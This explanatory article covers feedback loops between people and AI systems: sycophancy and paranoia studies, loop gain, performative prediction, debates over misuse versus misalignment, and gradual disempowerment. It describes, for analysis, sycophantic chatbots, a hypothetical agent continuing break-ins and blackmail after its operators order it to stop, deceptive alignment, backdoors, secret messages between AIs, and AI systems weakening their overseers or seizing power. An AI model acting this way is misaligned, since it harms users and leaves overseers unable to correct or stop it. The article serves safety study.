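# Feedback loops in which people and AI systems amplify each other's risks

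## What a feedback loop between people and AI is

People shape AI systems through the text they write and the behaviour they reward, and AI systems shape the people who use them. These influences form a feedback loop when something people do changes a system and the changed system then changes the people. AI safety researchers are concerned with loops in which going around once makes the people or the system more likely to cause harm.

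Suppose a user tells a chatbot that colleagues went to lunch without them, and asks whether the slight was deliberate. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable, and the user writes back with less doubt and another piece of evidence. A chatbot builds each reply from the whole conversation so far, so its next reply draws on text in which the suspicion already looks half proven. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 simulated conversations that opened with this complaint. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot, for ten turns each. Paranoia in the user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message (a coefficient of 0.45), and paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next one (0.37). Because no person took part and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots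 to reinforce paranoia, the result bears on how readily the model adapts to a suspicious user but doesn't show how a real user would respond.

### Two directions, and when they close

People raise the risk from AI when they reward a system for the wrong behaviour, or give it a harmful goal or access it cannot use safely. AI also raises the harm from people when it extends what they can do or changes what they believe and want. The textbook chapter *Misuse Risks* describes part of this second effect when it calls technology "an amplifier of intentions".

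Either effect can occur without the other. A fraudster who uses a language model to write better letters does more damage but doesn't change the model. A company that trains a model on the scores of raters who enjoy flattery gets a more flattering model, but the model doesn't affect those raters if they never use it. Both are cases of one-way amplification, an increase in harm with no demonstrated return effect. The second case would become a loop if, for example, users of the flattering model came to expect flattery and scored it even higher, and the company trained its next model on their scores.

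Misuse and misalignment, two standard terms in AI safety, fit the one-way cases better than the closed ones. Misuse is harm from an AI system that does what a person with a harmful aim wants. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws a similar line between intentional and unintentional harm. The lunch conversation fits neither category well, because the user has no harmful aim and the chatbot gives the user more or less what the user asked for. It is closer to what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risk, which covers harm that arises from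 how AI changes human behaviour, organisations or society. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) likewise treats bias as a property that emerges from models, users and organisations together. Such an arrangement can be called a coupled socio-technical system, in which the behaviour of people, institutions and software depends on one another, so that nobody can assess one of them alone.

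### The routes

People influence an AI system most quickly through their prompts. The model bases its next answer partly on what the user types, and many products also store facts about the user in a memory that carries over to later conversations. Neither changes the model itself, so without such a memory, the effect ends when the user starts a new conversation.

In training on human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. Dohnány and colleagues argue that because raters enjoy having their beliefs validated, a model may learn to validate beliefs whether or not they are accurate. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own good.

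Published text is a third route, and the hardest to trace. Developers train language models on huge amounts of writing, and people now produce some of that writing with a model's help or under its influence. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes how biased outputs affect human decisions, and how the results of those decisions enter the text and feedback from which the next model learns. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) connects this to an older idea, performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts because people act on it. It also notes that people hired to label training data sometimes pass the work to another AI model, so some of the ratings come from AI instead of people.

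People also decide whether a system may run code or spend money, and how much to invest in its successor. Good results encourage them to allow more. AI research can form such a loop, in which better AI makes research more productive and the research produces better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this loop and warns that neither step is automatic. A model may improve at general tasks without relieving the bottleneck in research, and more research output may not produce better systems.

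AI can also influence people through their beliefs, as in the lunch conversation and in the effect that Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes their findings. Sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, and increased their trust in the AI and their dependence on it. The second finding also matters for people's influence on AI, because ratings record people's trust and preferences.

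AI also changes what people can do. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the improvement in a person's performance with AI over a stated baseline without it. Uplift may enable a person to do more harm, but it doesn't by itself affect the model in return. AI changes incentives more slowly, and those changes affect organisations more than individual users. A developer has a reason to keep its chatbot agreeable if that retains customers, and a firm has a reason to delegate work to AI if its rivals do.

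### Loop gain

Whether a closed loop matters depends on its loop gain, the factor by which one full pass around the loop multiplies a disturbance. In the simplest case, the loop gain is the effect of people on the AI multiplied by the effect of the AI on people.

If a group's judgements lean 2 points in one direction, and an AI system trained on them leans 1.5 times as far, the system leans 3 points. People who consult the system and take on 0.8 of its lean then lean 2.4 points. Each round multiplies people's lean by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is the loop's gain. If each new version of the system learns from people's latest judgements, their lean after five rounds is 2 × 1.2⁵, or about 5 points. When people take on only half of the system's lean, the system exaggerates as much as before, but the gain is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and less than 0.5 points remain after five rounds. The loop can therefore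 fade even when the AI amplifies bias, and researchers who studied only the AI could not distinguish the two cases.

However, a gain below 1 does not guarantee a small effect. The second calculation assumed a single disturbance at the start. If an outside source instead adds 2 points every round, a gain of 0.75 makes the total level off at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 points. With a gain of 1 or more, the total would grow without limit in a linear model.

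Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, derived a threshold of this form for one AI and many users. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each user's belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. With N participants, including the AI, the critical point is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. In their numerical runs, the group's estimate approached the truth when this product was 0.9, but when it was 1.1 the group settled confidently on a false value in every run. The product grows with the number of users, so weak influence on each person can be enough to exceed the threshold. With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1.

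Gain measures growth per pass, not per hour. At a gain of 1.2, a disturbance doubles in about four passes. In a chat, a pass takes minutes. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, measured influence in the chat logs of 19 people who had gone through delusional episodes. They found that the influence of one delusional message on the other party halved in less than one of that party's turns, though the effects of frequent messages could accumulate. When a loop runs through training, a pass takes the months between one model and the next, so four passes might take two years. Loops through institutions are slower still. For example, an agency hands a class of decisions to software, the staff who used to make them move on, and some years later managers with nobody left to check the output hand over more decisions. No single user sees either of these slower loops complete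 a pass.

The simple product leaves out each party's influence on itself, which Mehta and colleagues found to last longer than its influence on the other. The gain may also change over time. For AI research, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists computing power, energy, data and diminishing returns among the possible limits on a reinforcing process, and concludes that a feedback structure alone does not determine how the process will grow. The gain can be hard to read from a progress curve. In the model of AI-assisted research in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be fast with a gain below 1, because research was productive to begin with, and the gain can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates.

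### Damping

Damping is anything that lowers the gain. Examples include the colleague explaining that the lunch was arranged at the last minute, a chatbot refusing to speculate, and a rule limiting what an AI agent may do. Some damping acts on what goes back into training. In the mathematical model in *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), a regulator restores stability by filtering out enough of the errors that come from AI.

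Another kind of feedback loop changes how much weight a repeated claim receives. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested language models in a simulated loop in which each round added one AI report and one to three human repetitions of it, with no new evidence. The number of repetitions rose with the model's confidence. Training models to discount reports that repeated earlier ones reduced drift and error by 65 to 91 per cent on average, depending on the model and the measure. Because a formula simulated the human responses, the study shows that discounting can work but doesn't estimate how well it would work with real people.

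People can also dampen a feedback loop among AI systems. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-revision experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance.

AI can also remove damping that was already there. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the errors of language models and those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT. A biased forecaster may reconsider when a colleague disagrees, but a model with the same bias will seem to confirm the forecast independently. Replacing the colleague with the model therefore raises the gain, even if the model doesn't exaggerate the bias.

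### What a study must show

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) is an early general account of these feedback loops. It defines coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other, and it deals mainly with recommenders, the systems that suggest posts, products or routes. A platform trains its recommender on users' choices, the recommender's suggestions influence their next choices, and the platform then trains on those choices too. One of the paper's cases is Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers off congested highways and into its narrow streets that residents could not get out of their driveways. The apps base their advice on travel times, which change when drivers follow it. Such a loop can also correct itself, because a recommended road that fills with cars becomes slower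 and is no longer worth recommending.

Pedreschi and colleagues reviewed the research and found only a handful of studies that examined the loop at all. The usual data record what users chose at one moment but not the recommendations that came before, and platforms do not reveal how often they retrain their models. Pedreschi and colleagues therefore called for data that track each round of recommendations, users' reactions to them, and retraining on those reactions. Two years later, Qiu and colleagues made much the same criticism of research on language models, where most studies had examined only AI's influence on humans.

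To establish a feedback loop, a study must show that people change the AI system in the relevant way, that the system changes people, and that what people did to the system comes back through it to alter what they do next. Studies most often miss the third condition. Strong evidence of each effect from separate settings does not establish it, because the people who shaped a model may not be the people it affects, or the effect may never reach the data from which the next model learns.

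*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment that came close to demonstrating such a loop. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but the participants called 53 per cent sad. An image-recognition network trained on their answers called 65 per cent sad. New participants, who saw the network's answer after giving their own, went from calling 50 per cent of the sets sad to calling 56 per cent sad. That meets the first two conditions, and a lean of about 3 points in the first group became about 6 in the second, a gain of roughly 2. But nobody trained the network again on the answers of the people it had swayed, so this figure describes a single pass from one group to another, and whether a second pass would have doubled the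 lean again is unknown. The network also didn't always amplify bias. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt, it reproduced the tilt without enlarging it.

Mehta and colleagues analyzed long exchanges between the same people and the same chatbots, so their chat logs could show each influencing the other. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs better than one without influence from chatbot to person. But the researchers did not intervene in the conversations, so a person's condition worsening for some other reason could have produced a similar sequence of messages. The researchers call dependence over time necessary but not sufficient for causation. An experiment that tried to deepen people's delusions would settle the question, but they rule it out as unethical.

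## The argument for assessing human intent and AI behaviour together

AI safety researchers usually sort possible disasters by who, if anyone, intended the harm. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, empties the bank accounts of a thousand pensioners. It is misuse if a thief told the agent to do it. It is misalignment if the owner asked the agent to raise money for a charity and it stole because that was the quickest way. It is an accident if the owner told the agent to pay the pensioners and a software fault reversed every transfer.

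Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, counts even an AI system's competent pursuit of a bad goal as an accident if no human intended it. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who leads safety research at Google DeepMind, separates accidents from what she calls optimized misalignment and adds systemic risk as a category. Both treat misuse as a separate category.

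Critics think this sorting goes wrong when human intent and AI behaviour both contribute to a disaster. A feedback loop such as the lunch conversation is the extreme case, because the intent and the behaviour each partly cause the other. Most critics make the weaker claim that a disaster may need both a human choice and an AI behaviour. Two causes can both be necessary without either changing the other, as when someone lights a match near a gas leak.

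### Whose aims a disaster reflects

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines Bob, a business owner who can buy an AI system to plan his company's strategy. His business will thrive with the system and struggle without it. In the long run, such systems also gather resources and influence, and they pursue only the nominal success of certain businesses. Bob suspects that if people keep buying them, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping many 21st-century businesses going.

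Grace finds that each of the usual labels fits part of this story. The AI systems' values prevail, which suggests misalignment. But Bob saw the outcome coming and preferred it to a long human future in which his own business did worse, which sounds to Grace like misuse. The legislators who left the decision to people like Bob may have done so by mistake. She concludes that the disaster required both Bob's choice and the AI systems' values, so it makes little sense to trace it to either one alone.

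Part of this result depends on a broad definition of misuse. Bob uses a lawful product for its advertised purpose and doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he cares more about his business than about people who will live centuries later. If misuse requires a harmful aim, Bob isn't misusing the product, and the story is a case of misalignment that customers tolerated. The story also isn't a feedback loop yet, because Bob's money helps the AI and its advice helps Bob, but neither Bob nor the AI changes the other's goals. It would become one if, for example, firms with such systems drove firms without them out of business, forcing the next owner to buy one.

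The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the labels for a different reason in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). "X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. Krueger thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended the harm. He expects most of the danger to come from people in between, who don't want a catastrophe but knowingly accept some chance of one for a large personal benefit.

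Several readers defended the old terms. In a reply to Krueger's post, Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", was more likely to let everyone escape blame, because it locates the problem in the structure rather than in any particular person or company. Another commenter wanted to keep a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its developers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to, since newcomers tend to assume that any talk of extinction is about the second. A further reply classed the mixed case of a would-be dictator whose AI doesn't obey him as an accident, because his aim makes no difference if he cannot achieve it.

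Krueger clarified that he objected mainly to treating the two words as if they covered every case. So much of the exchange is a disagreement about what "accident" implies. But he is right that the two categories leave no obvious place for harm that someone foresaw but nobody intended.

### The incentives behind the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already called this kind of harm a structural risk. Such a risk comes from the way a technology changes people's environment and incentives, and it can arise even if the technology works as intended and nobody misuses it. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war without anyone misusing the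 railways. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the usual labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse will try to stop the malicious user, and someone who thinks in terms of accidents will try to make the engineer more careful. In many situations neither effort would change the risk much, because another person under the same pressure would do the same thing. If Bob refuses the strategy system, his competitor buys it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

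Their modern example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

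Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask both how AI changes structures and how structures change decisions about AI. Together, these effects would form a loop in which AI intensifies competition, and competition leads people to build or deploy AI less carefully. Each of their examples shows only half of this loop. In their nuclear example, AI changes the pressure on people. They suggest that AI could help states find one another's hidden nuclear forces, and that the fear of losing those forces would push even a defensive state to strike early. In the Uber example, pressure led people to switch off the AI system's brake, but nothing in the case shows that this added to the pressure on anyone else.

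### Agents and misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, went further in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) and proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A person who misuses a tool has to direct it throughout. As AI systems become agents, misusing one increasingly means giving it a harmful goal and leaving it to work alone. It may then take the same steps, such as acquiring money or hiding from its overseers, as an agent that developed the goal on its own. Ngo said the two processes look "identical in many ways except for the very first bit".

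Ngo argues that much of the technical work is therefore the same. Developers monitor their models' behaviour to catch misalignment and their users' activity to catch misuse, so the monitoring systems overlap. Researchers look for unusual inputs that radically change a model's behaviour, both to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well until circumstances change and then follows a different aim, and to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted to make a model misbehave. He also compares secret messages between AI systems with jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around a model's safeguards, because both are outside inputs that might make a model do something bad.

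These parallels hold better for detection than for prevention. A person chose the backdoor's trigger, so a developer can vet staff and suppliers, and the police can look for a culprit. If a model became deceptive through ordinary training, there may be no culprit, and vetting people would not have helped.

Ngo thinks the size and position of the actor matter more for governance than whether a human or an AI originated the harm. If terrorists are the people most likely to build biological weapons with AI, there is a case for restricting open-source models. That conclusion may reverse if states are the most likely builders, since they will have powerful AI anyway and open models could help everyone else defend themselves. Similarly, a misaligned system on a lone server is a different problem from one that an army has deployed throughout its forces.

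Ngo therefore proposes the misaligned coalition as the unit of analysis, meaning a group of humans and AIs that is trying to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. It may be unclear whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, but he claims that people working on safety mostly don't need to know.

One way to test this is to see what happens when the humans change their minds. Suppose three executives of an electricity company tell an AI agent to gain control of their regulator by breaking into its email and blackmailing officials. Two weeks later, they become afraid of going to prison and order the agent to stop. If it does, their fear was enough to end the coalition.

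But the agent might carry on, perhaps because its training made it persist with assigned tasks, or because it had passed the work to other agents that never received the order. The break-ins would then have changed from misuse to misalignment when the executives changed their minds, because nobody wants them any more, even though the agents are doing exactly what they did the day before. This supports Ngo's position. Someone monitoring the agents would see the same break-ins throughout and could raise the alarm without knowing which label applied.

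The threat of prison no longer helps to stop the agents, because the people it could frighten have already given up. Somebody has to revoke the agents' passwords and shut down the computers they run on. Who is in charge of a coalition may therefore matter a great deal for ending it, though little for detecting it.

A coalition's human members are also its weak point, because any of them might refuse an order or go to the police. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that applies Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, argues that automating research leaves fewer people in a laboratory, and so fewer potential whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny. A coalition that replaces its human members with obedient AI agents likewise loses a check on the feedback loop.

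None of this requires a feedback loop, because a coalition can consist of people with a fixed aim and an agent that pursues it. A loop forms only if the agent's work changes what the people want or allow. For instance, an easy success with the regulator might persuade the executives to target the ministry next and give the agent a bigger budget.

### What the division is still good for

The best reason to keep the old categories of malfunction, misuse and misalignment is that their remedies differ. *Alignment is not all you need* describes a common view of these remedies. On this view, malfunctions should become rarer as systems become more competent. Society can handle most misuse by the means it already uses against bioterrorists, and by making its infrastructure harder to attack. Nobody is sure what would work against misalignment.

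The remedies can even conflict. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "bad principal problem", which is how to prevent malicious people from having powerful AI that is aligned to them. A principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Better alignment doesn't solve this problem, because an AI system that does exactly what its operator wants is more useful to a malicious operator than an unreliable system would be. The proposed remedies instead act on people and their access. Governments can keep malicious groups away from large computing clusters, limit the open release of the most powerful models and punish misuse as a crime. Researchers could easily miss that reducing misalignment may increase misuse, or the reverse, if they merged the two into one quantity or studied each in isolation.

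Responsibility also differs. Courts generally treat a person who intended a death more severely than one who was reckless, and a reckless person more severely than a careless one. In the electricity case, the executives gave a criminal order, while the developer at worst sold an agent that ignored a command to stop. Calling them all parts of one misaligned coalition doesn't help a judge decide how responsible each one is. Shah's worry about the word "structural" applies here too.

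Human and AI aims may also last for different lengths of time. Punishment can deter people, and people sometimes tire of a plan or regret it. An AI agent's goal may last as long as any copy of the agent keeps running, and the copies can multiply.

There is also a political reason to keep separate names for misuse and misalignment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that policymakers increasingly know about misuse and have begun to address it, but are less aware of misalignment. If the two shared a name, officials might address only misuse and believe they were addressing both.

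A classification can keep the information without forcing every risk into a single category. The AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, codes three attributes of each risk separately: entity (human or AI), intent (intentional or not) and timing (before or after deployment). In its first version, the coders attributed 51 per cent of the risks to AI and 34 per cent to humans, and classed 35 per cent as intentional and 37 per cent as unintentional. These figures describe how the literature presents risks, not how often the harms occur.

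A scheme of this kind works less well for loops. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds further fields, including the number of agents involved and whether the causes combine linearly. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, and lists the responsible entity as "variable". If humans and AI systems keep changing each other, the question of which one caused the harm may have no stable answer. Coding by entity and intent is still worth keeping, but assessors also need to record whether the effects came back to the people or systems that produced them.

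### From interacting harms to catastrophe

Combining the categories matters more if the harms interact, and Bales thinks they may. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and Bales argues that AI could cause one even under fairly mild assumptions. In his scenario, no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent seeks unlimited resources. But AI becomes much more capable, and people use it throughout the economy, the armed forces and research. He aims to show that catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate under these conditions, not that it is likely.

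The first of his three premises, which he calls HARMS, is that AI will do several distinct kinds of damage. He lists accidents and misuse, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and biological weapons. He also includes falling wages and concentrated wealth, which can occur without a malicious person or a faulty system. HARMS can be true without a feedback loop, because each of these harms could result from one-way amplification.

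INTERACTION is the premise that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. Bales's main reason is that some of them would weaken society's ability to cope with the others. Unemployment and inequality can produce unrest, especially when people who expected to join the elite cannot do so and draw on popular anger. Repeated emergencies exhaust staff and use up money, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for private protection have less reason to fix public problems, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what those problems are.

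One risk can also amplify another without a feedback loop. Suppose a cyberattack and a disinformation campaign would each do 10 units of damage alone. If the campaign leads people to ignore official instructions and so doubles the damage from the attack, the total is 30 instead of 20, even though the attack has no effect on the campaign.

Bales mentions feedback loops only in a footnote. In his example, disinformation disrupts society and raises unemployment, unemployment leaves people alienated, and alienated people believe more disinformation. He finds such loops particularly worrying when the intensification shrinks slowly or not at all with each cycle, that is, when the gain is close to 1 or higher.

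The last premise, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Bales describes three ways this might happen. Power could become concentrated in a few people, companies or states and remain there. People could also hand most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or maximise a measurable stand-in for welfare, such as GDP. Finally, AI systems could seize power. They could do so with less capability and a weaker tendency to seek power if people had already handed over much of their control and could no longer organise a defence.

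Even CATASTROPHE doesn't always need a gain above 1, because a steady supply of new harm can have the same result. Suppose AI does 10 units of new damage to institutions each year, and the loop has a gain of 0.8 per year, meaning that 80 per cent of the accumulated damage carries over. The total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50. If the institutions can't survive 40 units of damage, they collapse in the eighth year. With a gain of 0.7, the total never gets past about 33, and they survive. The outcome in this example depends on how far the gain is below 1.

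One part of the argument does depend on a gain above 1. Bales suggests that an initial concentration of power could intensify as those with the best access to AI use it to gain more power. A modest lead can grow into lasting control without outside help only if each advantage produces a larger one. Bales does not estimate whether this would happen, and he calls all three pathways speculative.

Bales also deliberately leaves out most of the effects that could weaken these feedback loops. A dramatic accident might lead to stricter regulation, and a society in visible trouble might become more cautious about AI. He mentions both possibilities in footnotes, but he is studying how things could go badly, and he doubts that greater caution would make up for a reduced ability to act. His approach is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it gives little guidance on how probable they are.

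### Gradual disempowerment

Bales's scenario contains plenty of visible trouble, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that could look like progress for most of the way. This route does not require malicious people or AI systems that seek power. Kulveit and colleagues also presented the argument at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper, meaning one that defends a view.

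Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve human wishes fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People keep these systems responsive partly deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without them. For example, a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough people willing to pay and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second kind of influence because no one has ever seen a society without it.

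If AI takes over people's work, they lose the influence that came from being needed, and the influence they exert deliberately weakens too. A worker without wages has little influence as a consumer. A state funded by taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' income, much as an oil state does. Another premise is that where companies and governments already profit from things that are bad for people, AI will help them do those things more effectively.

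The next premise is that the economy, the state and culture influence one another. For example, a company can use its wealth to influence regulation, and favourable regulation can make it wealthier. If all three systems move away from human interests, people may become unable to influence events or command resources. In the worst case, they could be unable to get what they need to live.

The premises about work and influence don't depend on a feedback loop. Employers may replace people with AI because it is cheaper, and this reduces human influence even if the loss doesn't speed up further replacement. The exchange between wealth and regulation is a loop, and the conclusion relies on it more heavily, because people who had lost 40 per cent of their influence might use the remaining 60 per cent to prevent further losses. For a partial loss to become complete and permanent, either AI must keep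 reducing human influence faster than people can restore it, or the loop must have a gain above 1.

Kulveit and colleagues explain that pushing back might fail because the means people would use to correct the decline, such as elections and strikes, also decline. As long as voters and courts reverse enough of each loss, the gain stays below 1 and the loss fades. If they become too weak to do so, the gain can rise above 1 even if the AI systems have become no more harmful. Using one system to rescue people from another can also move the problem. A government that protects people from the economy gains power in the process, and people then depend more on it staying responsive.

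AI systems could also weaken their overseers directly. *Engineering a Safer World* treats loss of control as a series of breaches and escalations, in which AI affects the institutions that are supposed to control it. Propaganda can distort political decisions, lobbying can weaken regulators, and sabotage can corrupt safety research. The essay also describes possible loops in the other direction, in which AI tools help governments anticipate problems or protect people from manipulation, and so strengthen the oversight of later systems.

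None of these works measures how strongly a feedback loop amplifies its effects in a real economy or state. The case for gradual disempowerment is therefore good evidence that the mechanism is coherent, but much weaker evidence that it would continue all the way to disempowerment.

### Slow adoption and resilient institutions

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out feedback that counteracts the risk. He makes the same criticism of a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. In both, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He finds this hard to reconcile with the history of technology, in which people organise, form movements and counter-movements, and sometimes refuse an invention. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland,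 for whom a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

The criticism is fair about the lack of conflict, but opposition doesn't always dampen a loop. One of Jedlička's own examples, a bank run, is a reinforcing loop made entirely of human reactions, because customers who fear a collapse cause it by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt social break that people bring about because they expect advanced AI to arrive. Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that people's ability to organise is among the things they expect to erode. The disagreement is then about whether people will react while they still have enough influence to change the outcome.

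In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to think there will be time. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A laboratory can release a better model overnight, but a hospital has to test it, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period, with the slowest adoption where errors are most dangerous. They also expect people to remain in control and much human work to consist of supervising AI.

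Slow adoption makes each pass through a loop longer, which gives other people more time to correct the effect, though it doesn't by itself lower the amplification. Suppose a loop would multiply a disturbance by 1.5 per pass without correction, and that institutions remove 10 per cent of what remains every month. If a pass takes three months, about 73 per cent survives the corrections, so the gain is 1.5 × 0.73, or about 1.1, and the disturbance grows. If a pass takes two years, about 8 per cent survives, so the gain is about 0.12 and the disturbance nearly disappears.

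The essay also argues for resilience, the ability of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. They would therefore rely more on later defences, such as email filters and protection for the systems that attackers target. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control, where much of the response would involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Narayanan and Kapoor are far less worried than Ngo about AI seizing power, but these defences have something in common with Ngo's proposal, since a filter that blocks a fraudulent email works whether a thief requested the email or an AI agent produced it unprompted.

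In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputed the slow timetable. They argued that people in medicine, law and programming had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve them or reorganise. If so, a feedback loop between individual users and AI can run quickly even while official adoption is slow. Institutions may also fail to notice, and therefore to correct, uses of AI they never authorised.

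Slow adoption is also a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues already assume incremental change, and a slow loss of influence may provoke less resistance than a fast one. In the calculation above, the long pass helps only because institutions keep removing 10 per cent of the disturbance each month. If they remove 1 per cent, about 79 per cent of it remains after two years, and the gain returns to about 1.2. Removal could slow because governments are exhausted, as Bales suggests, or because they respond late. *Engineering a Safer World* takes the point about delay from Leveson's work on industrial safety, where standards can take years to change and so fall behind the technology they cover.

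Narayanan and Kapoor later joined members of the AI Futures Project in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which set out where the two camps agreed. Both agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of what they called strong AGI, roughly a system that can do almost any cognitive task as well as people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if developers built and deployed it in the near future, though they still disagreed about how soon that might happen. Both held that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems, so neither relied on slow adoption alone to keep people in charge.

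## Mathematical models of when a loop grows or dies out

Experiments with people seldom follow a feedback loop for more than one pass, but researchers can run a mathematical model of it for thousands. They have to assume how people and AI systems respond to each other. A proof then shows what must follow from those assumptions, and a simulation shows what follows for the numbers the researchers chose. Neither can show that real people respond as assumed.

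### Retraining on the effects of a prediction

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a prediction performative because acting on it changes the outcome. When the bank retrains its model on recent customers, it uses data that the earlier model helped produce. Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

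Suppose 10 out of every 100 borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and each default the bank predicts causes e more. If the bank uses the latest number of defaults as its next prediction, then

next = 10 + e × current.

When the loop gain e is 0.5, a first prediction of 10 defaults leads to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75. The numbers settle at 20, where the prediction comes true because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. When e is 1.2, the same first prediction leads to 22, 36.4, 53.7 and 74.4, and the numbers keep growing. Only 100 borrowers can default, so in reality something outside the equation would have to stop the growth.

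A prediction can also reduce the thing it predicts. Police who patrol the places where a model predicts crime may deter it, which makes e negative. With e = −0.5, a first prediction of 10 leads to 5, then 7.5, then 6.25, and the numbers settle near 6.7. The loop overshoots but still dies out, because the size of e is below 1.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with many parameters. Retraining converges if

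ε < γ/β.

ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model's parameters move by one unit, the data shift by at most ε units. The other two symbols describe the loss, the error score that training minimises, which can be pictured as a bowl with the best parameters at the bottom. γ (gamma) is the bowl's least curvature anywhere, so a high γ means steep sides and a clear bottom. β (beta) limits how quickly the slope can change when the parameters or the data change. If γ is high and β is low, a small shift in the data can't move the bottom far.

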